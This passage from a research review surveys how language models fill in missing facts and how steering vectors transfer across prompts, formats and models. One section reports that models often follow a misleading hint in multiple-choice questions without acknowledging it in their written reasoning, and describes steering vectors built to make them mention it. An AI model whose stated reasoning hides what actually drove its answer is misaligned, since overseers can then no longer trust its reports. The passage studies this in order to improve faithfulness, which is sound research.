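Facts about people also form a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each question. Training may teach a model that Anna lives in Paris but leave the cell for her country empty. *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination* (Peng, An and colleagues, 2025) examines when a model fills in such cells correctly.

They started with the prompts "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of", replacing X with 10,000 different words. For each word, they recorded the scores that a Llama 3 model gave to a list of cities after the first prompt and to a list of countries after the second. They then used half of the words to fit an affine map:

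country scores ≈ W × city scores + b

Each entry of the matrix W is the amount a country's predicted score rises when a city's score rises by 1, and b gives each country a starting score. Like other affine maps, the map defined by W and b doesn't require a common offset.

Predicted and actual country scores on the other half of the words had an average correlation of 0.89 in the 3-billion-parameter model. The study covered 111 prompts and models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some maps fitted well but had the wrong weights. For example, the scores for "X+1=" predicted those for "X+2=" with a correlation of 0.93, mainly because each number's score tended to rise in both prompts at once. The largest weight linked 4 in the first prompt to 4 in the second, whereas a correct map would link it to 5.

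When the team trained the 3-billion-parameter model on a new fact, the map partly predicted how the scores for the related question would change. Training the model on where someone lives should therefore also change its answer about their country, and the weights in W indicate which country it will favour. Maps fitted before a model's large-scale post-training, which turns it into a chat assistant, still worked afterwards.

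| Fact taught → related question | Correlation | Correct weights? | Related answer correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City → country | 0.89 | Often | 53.7% | 0.8% |
| English → Spanish name of city | 0.70 | Mostly | 39.1% | 0.4% |
| X+1 → X+2 | 0.93 | Rarely | 0% | 9.1% |
| Chief executive → company | 0.55 | Rarely | 4.3% | 1.0% |

The same mechanism produces an error for Indianapolis, whose weight was 0.15 for India and −0.05 for the USA. If training raises the score of "Indianapolis" by 10, the map predicts that the score of "India" will rise by 1.5 and that of "USA" will fall by 0.5. After learning that a person lived in Indianapolis, the model placed that person in India. In three cases where the model got the country right, the weight for the correct country was between 0.47 and 0.58.

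The weights don't determine every answer, because some countries start with higher scores than others. For Helsinki, the weight was 0.42 for Finland and 0.11 for Sweden, yet the model answered "Sweden", which was much more likely to begin with. Peng and colleagues found that new facts carried over well only when the map fitted well and had mostly correct weights. But all three pairs in that group concern places, so the result may partly reflect how well models have learned geography.

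The errors seem to come partly from the word embeddings. In another test, the team replaced all the model's middle layers with an average of the word embeddings and a single new feedforward network. They trained this small model on pairs of sentences about cities and countries, then taught it the cities of new people. It named the right country for these people 97.7% of the time. When the team swapped the countries, so that Shanghai went with Japan and Paris with China, accuracy fell to 22.7%. The embeddings already linked cities to their real countries, which made the true pairs much easier to extend to new people. The embeddings may also link "Indianapolis" to "India" because the words look alike. The team suggests this explanation for a similar confusion between Indonesia and India.

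### When the missing cell should stay empty

False links can also come from the training data. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained five language models on facts about invented people. The data gave everyone's city but only 20% of their languages, and the models had to work out the rest. In other versions, the second fact was unrelated to the first. For example, people who lived in Paris might code in Java.

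The score is the average position of the expected answer among ten candidates, counting from 0. Ranking the five languages above the other candidates, but in random order, would give a score of 2. With real pairs such as Paris and French, all five models scored between 0 and 0.13. When cities were paired with the wrong languages, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.19 and Llama-3-8B 1.18, but Mistral-7B scored 2.10 and Qwen-2-7B 4.55. Some models learned arbitrary links almost as well as real ones, while others did no better than chance.

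Huang and colleagues call these false links hallucinations. But if every Parisian in the training data writes Java, it is reasonable to expect the next one to as well. The model is wrong only if the pattern doesn't hold outside that data.

Their theory explains why training fills in such cells at all. They compare two versions of a one-layer transformer that can represent the same solutions. One has separate output and value matrices in its attention head, and the other merges them into a single matrix. Only the first learned to infer the missing facts. With separate matrices, gradient descent favours a product whose singular values have a small sum, which encourages different facts to share directions. A small grid shows the effect:

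| | Lives in Paris | Writes Java |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | x |

The sum of the singular values is smallest when x = 1, which makes the two rows identical. With a single matrix, gradient descent instead favours a small sum of squares, which is smallest when x = 0. Minimising the sum of the singular values therefore predicts that Ben writes Java, while minimising the sum of squares leaves his cell at 0. Both results are the same whether or not the link between Paris and Java is real.

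## How reliably does a direction carry over to new inputs and formats?

A vector taken from a list of English antonyms might work on words outside the list but fail in a multiple-choice quiz or in Spanish. There are separate tests for transfer to new items, to new formats or languages, to new datasets and to other models. Almost every study holds back some items for testing. Several compare formats, mostly for simple word tasks. Fewer test a vector from one dataset on another, and these tend to use only a few datasets. Most work on transferring vectors between models dates from 2025 and 2026.

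### Finding "not" and finding what it negates

Most tests of function vectors use single words. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, used sentences from reviews, such as "I do not call customer service often." One task was to find the negation word, here "not", and another was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it negates, here "call customer service often". They made function vectors and task vectors from prompts with ten worked examples, then applied them to sentences with different combinations of words.

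The tests used GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, and included only sentences for which the model had answered correctly with ten examples in the prompt. With a vector in place of the examples, GPT-J found the negation word in about 90% of these sentences and Qwen3-4B in about 80%. The models identified the scope of the negation in 0% to 50% of sentences, depending on the model, the type of vector and how the model had to write its answer. Task vectors, which replace a hidden state, generally did better on scope than function vectors, which are added to it.

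The success with negation words may not require much understanding of negation. Every sentence contained "not", "no" or "n't", so a vector that made the model copy one of these would be enough. Even with ten examples, the two models found the right word in only 62% and 64% of all sentences, about the same as a simple baseline. Scope depends on the structure of the sentence, so a model can't find it by looking for a fixed word. Li, Campbell and colleagues found that the effect of an inserted vector often fades after the first output, so long answers may add to the difficulty. But the vectors also had little effect on GPT-J when it only had to give the last word of the scope, so length can't be the whole explanation.

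### Eight ways to ask for an antonym

Nadaf tested whether function vectors depend on the wording of the prompt. For each of his 12 tasks he wrote eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and "What is the antonym of X?". He then applied the vector from each template to the other seven, which gave 4,032 combinations across six models. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, most tasks lost little accuracy:

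| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Plurals | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Capitals | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |

Vectors moved between similar templates, such as two questions, did no better than vectors moved between a question and a formula. The best predictor of success on a new template was how well a vector worked on its own template, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. The cosine similarity between the two templates' vectors was almost useless as a predictor, explaining at most another 1.1% of the variation in accuracy after Nadaf accounted for the task.

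However, every template names the task. A model that reads "What is the antonym of hot?" can often answer without any vector, and Nadaf's vectors worked best on tasks where the models already did well without one. They still raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. But the test only shows that a vector can strengthen a request in many wordings, which is easier than supplying a task the prompt gives no hint of. All eight templates also ask for an open answer.

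### The same concept in three formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that their function vectors changed drastically with the prompt format. They studied seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each concept appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice prompts in English. A multiple-choice prompt might ask about "spherical" and offer "unconstitutional", "flat", "demand" and "healthy", and the model had to answer with a letter. They used 50 prompts for each concept and format, or 1,050 in total, and tested four models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

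The team chose attention heads in two ways. For function vectors, they used activation patching, as Todd and colleagues had, but averaged each head's effect over all three formats.

For the other method, Opiełka and colleagues compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts by cosine similarity. Suppose there are four prompts, showing antonyms and plurals in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. A head that represents the concept should give similar outputs for the two antonym prompts and for the two plural prompts, while a head that represents the format should give similar outputs for prompts in the same format. They scored each head by the rank correlation between its similarities and an ideal pattern, with 1 for every pair that shares a concept and 0 for other pairs. Neuroscientists use the same method, called representational similarity analysis, to compare patterns of brain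 activity. A concept vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs.

In the larger Llama model, function vectors grouped by format. Vectors from prompts of the same type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while those for the same concept in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. The difference between word and letter answers doesn't fully explain this, because the multiple-choice vectors still formed a separate group when the team changed those prompts to require a word. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, although those from prompts of the same type still had an average similarity of 0.55. Some grouping by concept is expected, because the team chose the heads for it.

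The two methods picked almost entirely different heads:

| Model | Shared among the top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Expected by chance in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The last column is calculated from the total number of heads in each model. The heads at the top of the two lists differ, but the longer lists overlap about three to seven times as much as random lists would. Whether a head causes the right answer is therefore at least weakly related to whether it represents the concept.

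### What near-orthogonal vectors can share

The cosine similarity between function vectors from different formats can be close to zero even when the vectors share a small component, because the difference in format can be much larger. Opiełka and colleagues argue instead that a common "antonym" component would show up in the cosine similarity. But suppose the first coordinate of a vector stands for open-ended prompts, the second for multiple choice and the third for antonyms. The vectors (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.01, although their antonym coordinates are equal.

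The team's own patching results suggest that something like this may happen. The team inserted heads' average outputs from prompts in one format into prompts in another format with scrambled examples. In the larger Llama model, moving outputs from multiple choice to open-ended English raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average for the most effective head. In the opposite direction, the largest effect was only 0.02. So some information about the task does transfer between formats, at least one way. Cosine similarity is again a poor guide to whether a vector will work.

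This experiment also tested whether concept heads had failed to rank among the most effective heads only because the usual patching stays within one format. That was not the reason, since in all six combinations of formats, the five most effective heads included between one and four of the top five function-vector heads and none of the top five concept-vector heads.

### Which word follows "salty"?

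To compare the two kinds of vector, the team wrote prompts that demonstrate two tasks at once. Each prompt gives three English words with, for example, their antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, and ends with a new English word. Without steering, models tend to continue with French. For "salty", the larger Llama model assigned 49% probability to the first token of "salé", the French word for salty, and only 2% to the antonym "sweet".

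The team then added an antonym vector to the hidden state of the last token. The table shows the tokens that gained the most probability, in percentage points:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

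The function vector from French prompts promoted "su" and "dou", which look like the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for sweet, so it carried the language of the prompts as well as the idea of an antonym. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly promoted an opening bracket, because answers in those prompts look like "(b)". The concept vector promoted "sweet" in all three cases.

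Across all the concepts, function vectors had larger effects when the format matched, but often became weaker or even did harm when it didn't. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less with the format. The model's predictions after steering with vectors from different formats were also more alike for concept vectors. This comparison favours weak vectors, since a vector with no effect leaves the predictions unchanged whichever format it came from. The "salty" example is better evidence because the concept vector was both strong and consistent there. However, the team tuned the number of heads and the strength of the vectors on the antonym task, so this example may overstate how well both methods work.

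A more serious limitation is that concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples. In the "salty" prompt, by contrast, antonyms and French were already competing, and the vector only had to favour one of them.

The output language also seems to depend on the prompt rather than the concept vector. In a further test, the prompt mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations and ended with "vivo" (alive). Concept vectors from English prompts pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym "muerto", not towards an English word. In the original test, however, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the likelihood of French translations almost as much as function vectors from French prompts did, so they may carry a general signal for "foreign language".

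The researchers suggest that concept heads might detect the task and function-vector heads might carry it out, or that concept heads might be part of a backup mechanism. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The steering results show that later layers respond to a concept vector, but the patching results provide no evidence that models rely on it in ordinary prompts.

### "Next" has no common direction

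Some concepts may have no format-independent vector. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) tested "previous" and "next" in the two Llama models. In one version of the task, the model had to continue a familiar list, as in Monday to Tuesday or seven to eight. In two others, it had to find the letter or word just before or after an asterisk in a row of symbols.

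The concept vectors for antonyms were similar across languages, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, which dropped only to about 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The vectors for "previous" and "next" showed no such common representation and instead grouped by list or by whether the items were letters or words. This fits the evidence that models arrange weekdays in a circle. But these versions of the task differ in more than format, because the model has to recall Tuesday, whereas it only has to copy the letter after the asterisk from the prompt.

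*Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that a trained steering vector transferred better between languages with similar hidden states, and worked best on text that resembled its training data.

### Steering that backfires

Researchers often build steering vectors for behaviour from multiple-choice questions, using a method called contrastive activation addition. For a short-sightedness vector, a question might ask whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week. They run the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the other letter. The vector is the difference between the hidden states at the answer letter, averaged over many questions.

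Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering vectors were much less reliable than earlier demonstrations had suggested, according to Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat on dozens of behaviours. For many questions, steering made the desired answer less likely, partly because the models favoured particular answer tokens, such as "A" or "Yes". Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other. Prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour weakened the effect of steering. Vectors carried over best where the model already showed the behaviour without them.

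Braun looked for the causes in 36 of the same datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat. He made each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Steering was meant to raise the desired answer's score relative to the other answer's, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. The test questions had the same source and format as the training questions, so new questions alone are enough to make steering unreliable.

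More training data would probably not help much. For most datasets, a vector made from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one made from 500. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or five worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Nadaf similarly found that the angle between two function vectors is a poor predictor of how well one works in place of the other.

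### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun found two properties of the training data that were related to success. One is how well the individual differences agree in direction. He measured this by averaging their cosine similarities with the steering vector. The table shows two sets of three differences that produce the same vector:

| Individual differences | Average difference | Average cosine similarity |
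|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2), (1, 0), (1, −0.2) | (1, 0) | 0.99 |
| (1, 2), (1, 0), (1, −2) | (1, 0) | 0.63 |

In the second set, the vector represents only one of the three questions well, but this can't be seen from the vector alone. Among Braun's datasets, those with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect.

The other property is how well the two classes separate along the steering vector. Steering was also more reliable on datasets where they separated better. To measure separation, Braun projected each dataset's hidden states onto the line through the two class averages and divided the distance between the averages by the typical spread within a class. If the averages are 4 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1, the result is 4 and the classes hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 4, the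 result is 1 and they overlap heavily.

He concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is too simple to represent the behaviour. That is plausible, but his data don't rule out that another direction would have worked better. Other linear classifiers did separate the classes in the least steerable datasets, but he fitted them to 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, where a linear classifier can almost always find a perfect boundary, so this result isn't evidence either way.

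Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families. Their 38 datasets covered 26 personality traits and attitudes, 5 aspects of truthfulness and 7 of safety. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here μ is the steering vector, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the two classes, summed over all dimensions. If the class averages are 3 apart and each class has a total variance of 1, the ratio is 3²/(1 + 1) = 4.5. This ratio includes the spread in every direction, unlike Braun's measure, which includes only the spread along the steering vector.

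Within single models, the ratio's correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Steerability here means how steeply the preference for the desired answer rises with the strength of the vector. Across all models the correlation was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for a little under 60% of the variation. Controlling for either the dataset or the layer left the correlation at 0.74. Agreement between the individual differences predicted steerability almost as well, while two measures of the shape of the data, both more elaborate, predicted it less well.

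Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what the ratio measures using artificial hidden states with a known true direction. Each state was the sum of that direction and a few random directions that acted as noise. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction. It was only weakly related to the number of noise directions and unrelated to how much the directions overlapped. So a high ratio can indicate that averaging has found the right direction, provided there is a single right direction.

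The length of the vectors may explain part of these correlations. Braun added each vector without rescaling it, and the more steerable datasets tended to have larger differences. A longer vector shifts the activations more at the same nominal strength, and the signal-to-noise ratio rises with the square of the length. But doubling a vector should mostly enlarge its effect on a question rather than reverse it, so the link between agreement and the share of questions that backfire is more convincing. Both papers also rely largely on multiple-choice questions from the same collection, so neither shows whether the predictors work for open-ended text.

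### The setting can matter more than the source

These predictors are based on the data a vector came from. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) found that the setting in which they applied a vector mattered far more in their experiments than its source data. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. To build a vector that would make models mention the hint, the team took the average hidden state of reasoning that acknowledged it and subtracted the average hidden state of reasoning that did not.

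In Gemma-3 12B, the largest of three models, the vector for the professor's hint increased the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The gain was 10 points on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, and 6 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On MMLU, the share of hinted answers that the model gave without mentioning the hint fell from 31% to 5%. The other two models, Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3.5 9B, changed little overall.

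The team then applied vectors from each dataset to the other two, and vectors from each of four hints to the other three. Suppose a vector from GPQA goes to MMLU. Its effect there could resemble the effect of GPQA's vector on GPQA, or that of MMLU's own vector on MMLU. The results clearly favoured the second possibility:

| Correlation of the transferred effect with | Between hints | Between datasets |
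|---|---|---|
| The source's effect at home | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| The target's own vector | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The high correlations are somewhat inflated because the team measured the transferred vector and the target's own vector on the same questions. When they used separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 for hints and 0.75 for datasets, partly because smaller samples are noisier. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from MMLU and BBH did not help on their own datasets but did help on GPQA.

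The team's choice of method for making the vectors also made little difference. On MMLU, four methods gave gains of 24 to 28 points in Gemma-3 12B. One used artificial sentences instead of the model's own reasoning, and another trained the vector on a general statement about considering hints.

The team chose a separate layer for each combination of hint and dataset, so differences between settings may partly be differences between layers. Also, if some settings respond strongly to any disturbance, vectors from any setting would seem to transfer well to them. Comparing the vectors with random ones would show how much of the effect depends on their direction.

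Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made such a comparison for a different behaviour. They steered three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. They called a wrong answer uncertain if the model repeated it at most twice in five further attempts, and confident if it repeated it at least four times. None of these attempts produced the correct answer. The table shows how much more often the models abstained, in percentage points:

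| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Uncertain errors, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | +44 | +5 | +7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 | +4 | +9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +18 | +2 | +1 |

The effect depended heavily on where the vector was applied, because uncertain answers were easier to change. The direction also mattered, since random vectors had much less effect than the real ones, even though the two were matched by how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

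### From one model to another

Two models usually differ in width, and even models of the same width store information along different directions. To move a vector from model A to model B, researchers run both models on the same texts and fit a matrix M and a constant vector c, so that B's hidden state is approximately M times A's hidden state plus c. A steering vector v then becomes Mv, because v is the difference between two hidden states and c cancels in the subtraction.

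Several papers applied this idea to models of different sizes from one family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred vectors for the language of the reply between the Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The transferred vectors could change the reply's language without a prompt asking for it. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used the same approach to steer large models with vectors from small ones, but applied the full affine map, including the constant, which adds the same extra vector to the vector for every behaviour.

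*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a matrix that maps vectors from one model to another by matching the two models' unembedding vectors token by token, without running any text. Steering vectors mapped from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters steered the 8-billion-parameter model in mostly the same way as the originals had steered their own models. The method also worked between GPT-2 models.

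Sadeghi and Becker measured how much is lost when probes and steering vectors are moved between models from different families. They fitted maps between LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text that had no labels for truthfulness or sentiment. They then moved linear probes and steering vectors for both concepts between every pair of models, each way.

Steering vectors and probes have to be transferred from A to B differently, because rescaling the hidden states changes a steering vector and a probe's weights in opposite ways. The team therefore mapped steering vectors with the matrix from A to B. For probes, they used the transpose of a matrix fitted from B to A, which is equivalent to converting B's hidden state into A's and then applying the original probe.

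Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance performance at detecting the concept. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own vector, and in 11 of 12 cases they kept less than the probe did. For the "I don't know" vector, probes kept 89–96% and steering kept 30–79%. All steering vectors were compared at the same level of disturbance to unrelated text, so none could gain an advantage just by being applied more strongly.

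The gap between reading and steering may be smaller than these percentages suggest. The target models' own probes scored close to perfect, and near the top of this scale the score drops only slightly even when much of the separation is lost. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65–79% and did better than steering in 9 of 12 cases. However, 9 of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria the team had set in advance. The maps also explained only 13–47% of the variation in hidden states on texts about truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 48–70% on neutral text. Some of the lost steering effect may therefore come from the map rather than from a real difference between the models.

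A rotation is a stricter mapping between models than a general matrix, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. A rotation preserves every angle, and steering vectors and probes transform in the same way under it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. It fits the rotation on one set of concepts and tests it on others, excluding words that share a stem with those used for the fit. It compares the result with a random direction and with a rotation fitted to wrongly matched concepts. The models that receive the vectors include image classifiers and an image generator.
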